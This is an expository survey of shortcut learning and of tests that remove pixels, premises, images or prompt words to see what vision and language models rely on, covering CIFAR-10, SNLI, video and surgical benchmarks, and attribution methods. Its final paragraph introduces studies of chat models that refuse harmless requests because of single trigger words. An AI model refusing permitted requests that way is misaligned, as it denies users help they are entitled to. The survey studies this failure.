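On CIFAR-10, the original networks classified the selected pixels almost as accurately as the full images, and with slightly more confidence on average. New networks trained on the selected pixels came within about one percentage point of the originals' accuracy. Overconfidence can't explain the new networks' accuracy, which was measured on unseen examples.

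The original CIFAR-10 networks did no better than guessing when given random subsets of an image's pixels, while new networks trained on such subsets were right about half the time. As with ROAR, part of the original networks' failure was therefore due to unfamiliar inputs.

On ImageNet, the selection made much less difference. Inception v3 reached 71.4 per cent with selected pixels and 64.5 per cent with random ones. Random pixels did slightly better (85.4 against 83.7 per cent) when the true label only had to be among the network's top five guesses. A random tenth of the image is nearly 9,000 pixels at this network's input size, about as many as in a thumbnail of 95 by 95, so it probably still shows the rough shape of most objects. A network's ability to learn from a tenth of the pixels is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.

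The locations of the pixels are more suggestive. The pixels sufficient for Inception v3 to classify a photograph of a pizza lay mostly on the plate and the table. Those for a giant panda included bamboo, and those for a traffic light were in the sky. Across 1,000 images, the pixels were concentrated near the borders, but the gradient search may have contributed to this, because on CIFAR-10 it also favoured the edges and the exhaustive search did not.

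### What people could see in the fragments

Four people tried to classify 100 of the CIFAR-10 test images with at least half of the pixels masked. Their average accuracy was 19.2 per cent with 5 per cent of the pixels visible, 40.0 per cent with 30 per cent and 68.2 per cent with half. People classify about 94 per cent of the full images correctly, and guessing would give 10 per cent. Carter and colleagues suggest that the participants did better than guessing with the fewest pixels because they could use colour, such as blue for a plane or ship.

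This comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, who saw no labelled fragments beforehand, while the new networks trained on fragments of the whole training set. People might improve with practice. Pixels that a person can't interpret also aren't necessarily spurious. Fifty-one pixels from a dog's coat may look like noise, but they show the coat's colour, which is a real feature of the dog.

### Subset size, ensembles and dropped pixels

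If sparse, meaningless patterns cause mistakes, wrong predictions should need fewer pixels than correct ones. Carter and colleagues found that they did for all three CIFAR-10 networks at every confidence threshold they tried, both on ordinary test images and on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. The networks were less confident when they were wrong, but that doesn't explain the difference, because an image with lower confidence should need more of its pixels to stay above the threshold.

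The result is still a correlation. Subset size also varied by predicted class, so a network might use small subsets for some classes and make more mistakes on those classes for another reason. Comparing correct and incorrect predictions within each class would control for this.

Two changes to the networks made the subsets larger. The first was to use an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks reached 96.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.2 per cent for one network. The second was input dropout, which sets each pixel to zero with 20 per cent probability during both training and testing. It lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points but raised it on corrupted images by 5 to 6 points.

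Carter and colleagues conclude that ensembling and input dropout both reduce overinterpretation, because people recognised larger fragments more easily. That reasoning may not apply to ensembles. Carter and colleagues suggest that each member relies on a different pattern and the ensemble needs several of them at once. Its sufficient subset may then be larger because it combines several meaningless patterns, and a person might find the combination no easier to recognise. For input dropout, accuracy on corrupted images is better evidence of improvement than subset size, though it doesn't show that the networks now rely on the objects.

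### Fragments that fail on a second network but can train a third

Other networks trained on full images classified the selected pixels poorly. One ResNet18 classified its own 5 per cent pixel subsets with 94.8 per cent accuracy. On the same subsets, a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting point reached 25.8 per cent, a ResNet20 29.2 per cent and a VGG16 27.5 per cent. But new networks of all three architectures reached about 95 per cent after training on such subsets.

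These results are compatible if the images contain many patterns that predict the label. Suppose either of two patterns is enough to recognise a ship, and one network has learned the first while another has learned the second. Fragments selected with the first network preserve the first pattern but may lose the second, which would leave the second network with little evidence for the label. A new network trained on the fragments can still learn the first pattern. Carter and colleagues draw this conclusion, and add that the training data do not determine which of many possible rules a network will learn.

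Missingness bias probably also explains part of the failure. A network may fail on another network's fragments, even if both rely on the same pattern, because its training included no images that were 95 per cent blank.

### How much the choice of pixels could carry

A third possibility is that the new networks learned to recover the first network's prediction from its choice of pixels. The first network had seen the whole image, so its choice can carry information that the pixels alone don't. Jethani and colleagues' selector, for example, encoded a digit in the position of a single pixel. It learned this code because it was trained together with a predictor. *Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that methods of this kind can still leak information when a feature matters only through its sign. Backward selection involves no joint training, so an arbitrary code is unlikely, but the choice of pixels can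 leak the label even without such a code.

Suppose that every image in a collection of planes and horses contains equal amounts of blue and brown, in random places. A network tells the classes apart by shape and is right 95 per cent of the time. When all but one pixel is removed, it slightly favours "plane" if the remaining pixel is blue and "horse" if it is brown. Backward selection down to one pixel will keep a blue pixel whenever the network predicted "plane" and a brown one whenever it predicted "horse". A new network trained on these single pixels will also be right 95 per cent of the time, even though colour doesn't predict the class in the original images.

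This fits the definition of encoding in Puli et al., under which a selection encodes the label if knowing which features it kept helps to predict the label even when one already knows their values. In the example, knowing that a particular pixel is blue leaves the chance of a plane at one half, but also knowing that the selection kept that pixel raises the chance to 95 per cent.

Carter and colleagues report results that look a little like this. They trained each architecture on the pixels that each of the others had selected and got the following accuracies, in per cent.

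| Pixels selected by | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| ResNet18 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| VGG16 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| None (full images) | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |

The accuracy depends on which network selected the pixels and hardly at all on which network was trained on them. A ResNet20 did more than two percentage points better with 51 pixels selected by a ResNet18 than with the full image. Carter and colleagues take the success across architectures as evidence that the subsets contain valid signals not specific to one model. But a network that merely recovered the ResNet18's predictions would also score about 95 per cent. The selection might instead have helped by removing distracting content. Checking whether the new networks repeat the selecting network's mistakes could help distinguish these explanations.

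Another check is to train a network on the mask alone, without any colours. Rong and colleagues, whose mask-only network reached almost 80 per cent on CIFAR-10 for one attribution method, divide the information in a partly masked image as follows:

*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′).

Here *C* is the class, *M* the mask and *x*′ the image after filling in the masked pixels. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term on the right is the information about the class that the image adds once the mask is known. The second is the information about the class in the mask alone, and the third subtracts any part of this that cannot be recovered from the image. When the masked pixels are filled with a single colour, a network can easily find them, so the third term is close to zero and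 almost all the mask's information about the class counts towards the result. Carter and colleagues also filled with a single colour. However, Rong and colleagues used different selection methods, so their 80 per cent doesn't show how much information about the class is in the masks that backward selection produces.

A mask-only network would miss the leak in the plane-and-horse example, where the pixels' positions are random and the selected colour reveals the prediction. Training a network on random pixels and testing it on the selected ones, as EVAL-X does, could catch that leak. In the example, this network would be right only half the time. On CIFAR-10, high accuracy would show that the selected pixels are informative in themselves. Low accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the selected pixels might form clusters that rarely occur among random ones.

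The existing results give a lower limit on the accuracy that the pixels allow. A random choice of pixels can't encode the label, because it doesn't depend on the image. The 50 to 54 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the 64.5 per cent for Inception v3 on ImageNet must therefore come from the pixels themselves. This leaves 42 percentage points for ResNet20, and only seven for Inception v3, that might come from better pixels, from leakage or from both.

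### Hypotheses without premises

An experimenter can avoid this kind of leak by keeping the same part of every example, since a choice that never varies can't carry information about the label. This is easy with datasets whose inputs come in separate parts, such as a question and an image. A model that receives only some of the parts is called a partial-input baseline. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps:

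1. Decide which part of the input to use.
2. Reduce all training and test examples to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test it on the reduced test set.

The best-known case is SNLI, a dataset also used for input reduction, in which the answer should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67.0 per cent of the time, while always giving the most common label would be right 34.3 per cent of the time. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, it reached 52 to 54 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent for the most common label.

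The hypotheses reveal the label because of how crowd workers wrote them. Each worker saw a photo caption and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Many seem to have used the same tricks to save time. For true sentences, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or left out details. For sentences that might be true, they added a purpose or a descriptive word. For false sentences, they used a negation or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any other activity. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, because their examples for a caption about two dogs running through a field included "There are animals outdoors" and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts.

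In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly single words indicate a label. "Nobody" occurred 52 times in the SNLI hypotheses they counted, always in a contradiction, and 88 per cent of the 108 uses of "sleeping" were in contradictions. Each example is a valid contradiction, so a person reading them one at a time would not notice the pattern. Sentence length also helps predict the label, since about half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral.

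Poliak and colleagues tested hypothesis-only models on ten datasets. On six, the models did better than always guessing the most common label. These included SNLI, where they reached 69.0 per cent accuracy. On one dataset they reached 86.6 per cent, while the best published result for models that read both sentences was 80.6 per cent.

### Artifacts and background knowledge

A successful partial-input baseline doesn't necessarily reveal an artifact. In the dataset on which Poliak and colleagues beat the published record, one of the tasks is to judge whether somebody or something in a sentence was sentient. Even without the premise, a model can correctly guess that "experts" were and that "the campaign" was not. A model that does so has learned something about the world and about language, even if it isn't doing the task as intended. In another of the ten datasets, the makers created hypotheses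 by automatically replacing words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements often made the sentences ungrammatical. The model apparently learned to label these as not entailed. Of 50 hypotheses that it correctly labelled as entailed, 88 per cent were grammatical, compared with 20 per cent of 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed. This is an artifact, because grammar has no bearing on whether one sentence follows from another.

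The distinction matters more for large language models, which have already learned a great deal before being trained on a particular dataset. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) trains a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answer options from part of a benchmark's test set and tests it on the rest. Qwen2-7B learned little on MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images, although GPT-4o answered 52.3 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. So GPT-4o probably relied on what it had already learned rather than on patterns in the benchmark.

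Gururangan and colleagues also used their baseline to divide the SNLI test set into Easy examples, which it got right without the premise, and Hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models from that time scored 93.4 per cent on the Easy examples and 72.7 per cent on the Hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap partly supports this, but the Hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. A model that used hypotheses exactly as the baseline did would score zero on the Hard set, so the full model must have used the premise a good deal, or cues that the simple baseline missed.

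Removing the Easy examples from the training data may not solve the problem. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which creates a new artifact. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such cues across the labels instead. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) keeps a hypothesis-only model in the training procedure. Product-of-experts training generally multiplies the main model's probabilities by a biased model's, so the main model gains little from learning a cue that the biased model already uses.

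### A shortcut that no single part reveals

If the baseline fails, the dataset may still contain a shortcut that requires both parts of the input. Feng and colleagues showed this first with an extreme version of SNLI. They copied every example three times, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. Each hypothesis then appears with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance, while a full model can get the label directly from the premise.

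A premise-only baseline would expose that trick, so they built a second version that neither baseline can detect. They added one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and one to the hypothesis (B, D or F). The pair determines the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
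| **E in premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If all nine pairs are equally common, a model given only A has a one-in-three chance of predicting the label correctly, the same as with no code word. If it is also given D, it can predict the label, "neutral", with certainty. Each code word alone carries no information about the label, but the two together carry all of the information, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

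Real data don't contain code words, so Feng and colleagues looked for a cue of this kind in the original SNLI. They used BERT, a language model from 2018, which scored 88.3 per cent with both sentences and 70.1 per cent with the hypothesis alone. When they added the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, the score rose to 74.6 per cent. This gain of 4.5 percentage points corresponds to 15 per cent of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong.

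In one such example, the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". The hypothesis-only model predicted "entailment". With the word "camera" added, the model correctly predicted "contradiction", apparently because the training data contain several similar pairs in which someone smiles at a camera.

Feng and colleagues regard the extra noun as useless to a person, so they count the whole gain as an artifact. In their other example, the noun is "train", the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys", and the correct answer is "entailment". A toy train is a toy, so the noun is real, if incomplete, evidence for the answer, and it is doubtful that the whole gain is an artifact. The 15 per cent is therefore better understood as an upper estimate of what this one cue adds. The code words already prove the general point, whatever the exact figure.

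### Changing the premise under a telltale hypothesis

A strong partial-input baseline doesn't show that a model trained on the full input ignores the rest. Shah and colleagues' networks could have learned to tell cars from trucks, but they used only the digits next to them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether text models ignore the context by rewriting it in 600 examples so that the correct answer changed.

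They used RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, which scored 91 per cent on SNLI with both sentences and 70 per cent with the hypothesis alone. Half of the 600 examples came from SNLI and half from δ-SNLI, where a third sentence makes a neutral hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if a man is sitting in a restaurant, the sentence "He is browsing a menu" makes it less likely that he is already eating. RoBERTa scored 82 per cent on δ-SNLI with the full input and 65 per cent with only the third sentence.

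Srikanth and Rudinger chose examples that either the partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had got right, since these were likely to contain artifacts. One SNLI hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, the girl was walking an ox in a lush green field, which contradicted the hypothesis. In the new premise, she sits on an ox carrying her through the Sahara, which entails it. One researcher rewrote the examples, and the other labelled them without seeing the intended answers. Their agreement was substantial.

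A model that ignored the context would keep giving the old answer and get every rewritten example wrong. The full RoBERTa models instead scored as follows:

| Dataset | Original label | New label | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Entailment | Neutral | 50 | 0.76 |
| SNLI | Entailment | Contradiction | 50 | 0.76 |
| SNLI | Neutral | Entailment | 50 | 0.42 |
| SNLI | Neutral | Contradiction | 50 | 0.78 |
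| SNLI | Contradiction | Entailment | 50 | 0.90 |
| SNLI | Contradiction | Neutral | 50 | 0.78 |
| δ-SNLI | Weakener | Strengthener | 150 | 0.76 |
| δ-SNLI | Strengthener | Weakener | 150 | 0.75 |

A model that only counted the words in the full input got 16 per cent of the SNLI examples and 24.3 per cent of the δ-SNLI examples right. Srikanth and Rudinger take this as evidence that the new contexts didn't contain obvious giveaway words. However, the low scores partly result from the selection, since Srikanth and Rudinger had chosen many of the examples because this type of model gave the original answer.

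They conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be ignoring the context but not that it is. The results support this, but SNLI accuracy averages 73 per cent across the six rows, well below the usual 91, so the artifacts may still have influenced many answers. Rewriting some premises without changing the correct answer would show how much of the drop comes from the rewriting itself.

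Srikanth and Rudinger also write that the models were "consistently achieving above 70% accuracy" on the edited examples, but the model got only 21 of 50 right when the label changed from neutral to entailment. That is clearly worse than in the other rows, even allowing for the small sample. The model had no general difficulty recognising entailment in rewritten examples, since it got 90 per cent right when the original label was "contradiction". Perhaps the purposes and descriptive words that crowd workers added to neutral hypotheses led the model to predict "neutral" even when the new premise confirmed them. It may also be harder to write a premise that clearly entails so many details. If most of the 29 wrong answers were "neutral", that would fit the first explanation, but the model could also have answered "neutral" because it missed a detail in the new premise. Removing the added words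 from the hypotheses and running the model again would be a better test.

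## Withholding images and prompt words from large language models

With current large language models, researchers usually skip the training that a partial-input baseline requires. They take the trained model, leave out the image or some words of the prompt, and count how many questions it still answers correctly. This takes much less compute, but a correct answer may come from anything the model learned before the test.

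### Asking about a picture the model cannot see

A vision-language model takes pictures or video together with text and writes an answer. To test whether a benchmark for such models requires the pictures, researchers run every question with and without the picture, keeping the wording, answer options and scoring the same.

Models often decline to answer when the image is missing. *MANBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares models with people, therefore instructed models to choose an option even without an image. Without such an instruction, a low score may show only that the model reacted to the image's removal, as in the missingness bias of image classifiers.

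In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks to five smaller models from different companies, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and collected eight answers per question from each. Average accuracy was 66.7 per cent on AI2D, which asks about science diagrams, and 51.2 per cent on the expert-level questions of MMMU. They then discarded every question that the models got right more than half the time, or more than 80 per cent of the time for yes/no questions, which removed 40.7 per cent of the collection. Random guessing would rarely get more than half of the forty answers to a four-option question right, but a preference that the models share, such as for the longest option, could.

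Video benchmarks have the same problem. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the questions and answer options from three video benchmarks without the videos. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models in per cent.

| Model, without video | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 47.0 | 38.6 | 46.6 |
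| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that text alone is enough for 40 to 60 per cent of the questions. That is somewhat too high, because it counts lucky guesses. Suppose a model can work out the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. If guessing succeeds with probability *c*, its accuracy is *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, so

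*k* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

For GPT-5 on VideoMME, *k* is (0.482 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 31 per cent, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it is about 44 per cent. The problem is still large and has grown. VideoMME excludes questions that a leading model could answer without the video when the benchmark was made, but newer models can answer many of the remaining questions without it.

### Naming the surgical instrument

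*SurgCheck* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) added a third condition, which rewords the question and keeps the image. The benchmark has 29,635 questions about 1,933 frames from videos of gall bladder operations. Many of the questions name an instrument, as in "What action is the bipolar performing?" A bipolar seals tissue with an electric current, so its name strongly hints at the answer. The reworded version replaces the name with a neutral phrase and identifies the tool with a red box, an arrow or a description.

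They trained LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, an open model, on the original questions and tested it in all three conditions. It scored as follows, in per cent.

| Question about | Original wording, with image | Original wording, no image | Reworded, with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 79.4 | 72.6 | 29.7 |
| Target of the action | 52.6 | 47.8 | 36.9 |

The score of 72.6 without the image shows that the wording is enough to predict most of the actions. The score of 29.7 with the image and new wording is better evidence that the model relied on the original wording, because it mostly failed to get the answer from the image. Part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar phrasing, since the model had trained only on the original questions. Rewording them while keeping the instrument's name would show how much. Unfamiliar phrasing probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because rewording made little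 difference to questions about where one structure lies relative to another. On those, the model scored 20.3 with the image and the new wording, and 11.1 with the original wording and no image.

The models seem to have learned much of this shortcut from the benchmark's own training questions. Before that training, rewording lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points in the four models tested, and one of them improved slightly. After it, rewording lowered accuracy by between 3.7 and 8.0 points in all five models tested. However, the models answered fewer than three in ten questions correctly before the training, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

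The drop also depended on how the new question identified the tool. It was largest with boxes and arrows, and smallest with descriptions such as "the tool used by the operator's right hand". Shin and colleagues think that such descriptions encourage a model to use the visual context. A simpler explanation is that the description hints at the answer, since surgeons tend to hold particular instruments in particular hands. Some of their own examples suggest this, because the model also answered incorrectly when they removed a mention of the hand.

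### A benchmark that falls to 5 per cent

Removing the image can also reduce accuracy to almost zero. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks, kept the original questions for comparison, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four harder versions of each question. For one version, Gemini was given only the image, without the original question. Six open-weight models answered 40 to 69 per cent of the original questions correctly with the image and 5 to 9 per cent without it. On the new versions, accuracy without the image was 1 to 9 per cent.

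Singla and colleagues conclude that nobody can answer these questions from the text and general knowledge, but the low scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear. One of their sources is AI2D, where Yuan and colleagues' models were right two-thirds of the time without the diagram. An accuracy of 5 to 9 per cent is also far below the 25 per cent that guessing would give with four options, so probably either most of the questions required an answer in the model's own words or the models declined to guess. Either would lower the score without making the questions more dependent on the image.

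The six models were also fairly small. Singla and colleagues did not run the larger commercial models without images, partly to save money. In the video tests, the strongest models were also the best at answering without the video. On the version written from the image alone, five of the six models were right 10 to 16 per cent of the time even with the image, so removing it could not lower their scores much.

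### Why an answer can be right without the picture

The wording of a video question and its options may reveal the answer without the video. One question that Zhang and colleagues discuss asks how a cookie changes after being decorated, and the correct option is that it becomes more colourful. Another asks where somebody is pouring cooking oil, and the correct option is the wok, rather than the sink, the floor or the counter.

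A model can also answer some questions from world knowledge alone. People who climb down a cliff normally rely on a rope, so a model can answer a question about a climber's support without seeing the climb. The model may also have memorized the test question and its answer from its training data. Lastly, it may give the same answer to every question. If "3" is the correct answer to 45 of 100 counting questions, a model that always answers "3" scores 45 per cent without understanding any of them.

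A constant answer is the easiest of these to detect. Researchers can list the model's answers and compare its score with the score from always giving the most frequent label. In multiple-choice tests, they can also rotate the options. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues do this in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a benchmark of 2,366 manually written questions about Polish culture and language. They count a multiple-choice answer as correct only if the model picks the right option in every rotation. With four options, a model that guesses at random in each rotation has a (1/4)⁴, or 0.4 per cent, chance of succeeding, and one that always picks the third position never succeeds.

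Without the image, GPT-5.4 scored 24.0 per cent by this strict measure, compared with 0.4 per cent for random guessing. The score may still reflect hardly any knowledge of the answers, because rotating the options does not lower the score of a model that prefers one option for its content. If a model has no idea which of four castles a photograph shows and always names the most famous, it will name that castle in every rotation and be right about a quarter of the time.

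A text-only model trained on part of the benchmark, such as Qwen2-7B in the MMMU test, can reveal recurring patterns in the wording. It would miss a giveaway that occurs only once, like the decorated cookie. Rewording the individual question is a better check for one-off giveaways.

Knowledge and memorisation are harder to tell apart, because a model relying on either can still answer correctly when the options are reordered. New questions about the same facts can help if they have not appeared online. A model that knows about climbing ropes will still answer correctly, but one that has only memorised the old test will not.

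### Having the picture and using it

A model that can answer without the image may still use the image when given it, as Srikanth and Rudinger's models did with the premise. For example, the climber's rope may be visible, and the model may recognise it.

Zhang and colleagues subtract the accuracy without video from the accuracy with it and call the difference the visual gain. Because the gain is often smaller than the accuracy without video, they conclude that most of the performance comes from language, but the subtraction can't establish this. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly without the video and 60 with it. It may have gained ten correct answers and lost none, or gained 25 and lost 15. The totals also don't show whether it used the video on the questions it got right both times. The gain does show that a model could have reached most of its score without the video,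 so the score is poor evidence that it understands video.

Their training experiment gives a better reason to care about questions that can be answered from the text alone. From 263,071 training questions about images and videos, they kept only the 69.1 per cent that GPT-5-mini could not answer from the text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored up to 6.2 percentage points higher on video benchmarks after training on this subset than on the full set. The model had evidently learned little about video from the text-answerable questions, or had learned from them to pay less attention to the video.

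### Removing the question instead

Kołos and colleagues also ran the reverse test, giving the model the image and the answer options but no question. The table shows percentage accuracy on multiple-choice questions for four of the six model settings they tested.

| Model | Full input | No question | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 65.9 | 56.0 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B, with reasoning | 64.1 | 51.8 | 24.1 |
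| GPT-5.4 | 62.5 | 47.7 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 | 53.0 | 4.4 |

Across all six settings, accuracy without the question ranged from 39.5 to 56 per cent. It was zero on written-answer questions, as expected, and close to chance on yes/no questions.

The options explain the difference. If a photograph shows a stork and the options are a stork, a heron, a crane and a swan, a model can easily guess the question. A model that picks the stork has used the image, but its success is weak evidence that it understood the question. This matters because the benchmark is meant to cover Polish idiom and dialect. Kołos and colleagues had tried to prevent the problem. While writing the questions, they gave 11 models only the images and options, and they reviewed any question with a success rate above roughly 60 per cent.

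Claude Sonnet 5 scored 4.4 per cent without the image, but it may have declined to answer or changed its answer between rotations. Kołos and colleagues left the prompt unchanged when they removed the image. Adding an instruction to choose an answer anyway, as in *MANBench*, would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Masking one word at a time

Researchers can also keep the whole question and remove single words. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, mask one token of a prompt and measure how much this changes the probability of an answer that the model has already given. For a prompt *x* and an answer of *T* tokens *y*₁, …, *y*_T, the score of the token *x*ᵢ is

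| (1/*T*) Σ_t [ln *p*(*y*_t | *x* with *x*ᵢ masked, *y*_<t) − ln *p*(*y*_t | *x*, *y*_<t)] |,

where *y*_<t stands for the answer tokens before *y*_t. Suppose the answer has two tokens, which the model gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. With one prompt word masked, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.9. The logarithm of the first changes by ln 0.5 = −0.69 and that of the second not at all, so the word scores 0.35.

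For each masked token, the researcher runs the model once with the original answer supplied and records the probability of each token in that answer. If the model generated a new answer each time instead, the researcher would have to compare texts that might differ in length, wording and content.

The formula takes an absolute value, so a word that made the answer less likely can score as high as one that made it more likely. Averaging over the answer can also obscure effects on a few tokens. If masking a word affects only the first token of a fifty-token answer, the word's score is a fiftieth of the change, even if that token determined whether the model would help or refuse.

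For models that reason before answering, Liu and colleagues also keep the original reasoning fixed. This isolates the final answer but can hide how a word led to it. If the reasoning repeats the word and draws a conclusion from it, masking the word in the prompt may barely change the answer's probability.

### What a score for generated text refers to

A classifier gives one output for each input, whereas a language model produces a text token by token and reads each token it has written before choosing the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that scores for such a text have no definite meaning until the researcher has settled five things:

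- the quantity that the scores explain, such as a token's probability or its logarithm
- what stays fixed during the calculation
- which part of the output is to be explained, from one token to the whole answer
- how the model generates text, for example from left to right or by gradually filling in a masked text
- which tokens may receive a score.

Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every token can receive a score, much of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict it. If the French words stay fixed and only the prompt can receive scores, the credit goes mainly to "black". Both results are correct, but only the second shows which word of the prompt led to "noir".

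Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading scores of the first kind as if they were scores of the second. Suppose a model's summary of a document contains an invented fact, and the highest scores go mostly to the words that precede it in the summary. A misleading sentence in the document could have shaped those words, so a developer would be wrong to conclude from the scores alone that the document had nothing to do with the error.

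Nguyen applied integrated gradients to answers that a small language model, OLMoE-1B-7B, gave to 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier words received 29 per cent of the total score and the question 25 per cent. Most of the rest went to the markers that separate the parts of a conversation. When Nguyen held the earlier words fixed and scored only the prompt, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed. Using the logarithm of a token's probability instead of the probability itself also reordered the prompt tokens (rank correlation 0.47), although the two always rise and fall together.

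Choices inside the model can also be held fixed. Integrated-gradients scores should add up to the difference between the model's output for the real prompt and its output for a blank one. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the selection can change abruptly as the calculation moves from the blank prompt to the real one. With 200 steps, the scores missed this total by a median of 47 per cent when the model reselected the sub-networks at every step, and by 17 per cent when the selection stayed as it was for the real prompt. Missing the total does not show that the scores rank tokens poorly. In a test that deleted the highest-scoring tokens first, the scores did better than random orders for 91 per cent of the answer tokens.

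### Keeping the lowest-scored words

Another way to check scores is to delete many tokens at once. Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FRUGALPROMPT*, did this to make prompts shorter and cheaper. An attribution method scores each token in the prompt using BERT, a small language encoder. The large model then receives only the highest-scoring tokens, in their original order. For comparison, they also tested prompts that kept only random tokens or only the lowest-scoring ones.

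The table shows results in per cent for two models from around the start of 2025, with scores from the GlobEnc method. The sentiment column gives the F1 score, which is almost the same as accuracy here.

| Tokens kept | Sentiment (o3-mini) | Commonsense questions (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) | Maths problems (o3-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95.5 | 88.0 | 96.1 |
| Highest-scoring 80% | 95.6 | 87.9 | 72.4 |
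| Random 80% | 95.1 | 85.0 | 37.3 |
| Lowest-scoring 80% | 91.4 | 76.4 | 4.0 |
| Highest-scoring 50% | 93.2 | 82.7 | 33.2 |
| Random 50% | 88.6 | 71.3 | 5.8 |
| Lowest-scoring 50% | 61.6 | 62.5 | 1.4 |

Given only the lowest-scoring 80 per cent of the tokens, o3-mini still judged sentiment almost as well as with the full text, but it solved hardly any maths problems. A review usually expresses its verdict several times, so a model that doesn't see "good" can still rely on "liked". A maths problem often gives each number only once, so a missing number can't be recovered from the rest of the text.

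The 80 per cent rows overstate how useful the lowest-scoring tokens are, because the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring 80 per cent share three-quarters of their tokens. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring halves share none, and the gap between them on the sentiment task is more than 30 points. GlobEnc's ranking was therefore informative on all three tasks. However, deleting the lowest-scoring fifth of tokens lowered the maths score by 24 points, so the ranking did not identify tokens that a model can safely do without.

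DecompX, the other attribution method, failed this test on sentiment. Given the half of the tokens that DecompX scored highest, o3-mini was right 64.1 per cent of the time, compared with 69.6 per cent for the lowest-scoring half and 89.3 per cent for a random half. On maths, however, DecompX's highest-scoring 80 per cent of tokens gave 85.0 per cent accuracy, better than GlobEnc's. A method's scores may therefore be useful on one task but not on another.

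One reason is that scores for single tokens leave out how tokens work together. Raiyan and colleagues prove that deleting *q* tokens raises the model's loss by at most

*C* × (sum of the deleted tokens' scores) + (γ/2) × *q*(*q* − 1).

The constant *C* bounds the harm from deleting a single token with a given score, and γ bounds the extra harm from deleting any two tokens together. Deleting 20 tokens affects 190 pairs, and deleting 40 affects 780, so the γ term can soon dominate. Raiyan and colleagues did not estimate either constant or check whether BERT's scores match the effect of deleting a token on the larger models. The scores therefore do not show what o3-mini relied on when given a full prompt.

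The researchers suggest that the models did well on incomplete prompts partly because they had seen the test questions in training. They acknowledge that world knowledge, clues in the answer options and frequent labels could also explain the results, as with missing images, and that telling these explanations apart would require new or altered test questions.

### Refusals that follow a single word

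Chat models learn from examples to refuse harmful requests, but they sometimes refuse harmless ones too. Several studies from 2026 trace many of these mistakes to single words. A word that occurs often in harmful training requests predicts the label "refuse", but whether a request is harmful depends on what the person wants to do. A model that refuses because of the word itself has learned a lexical shortcut.

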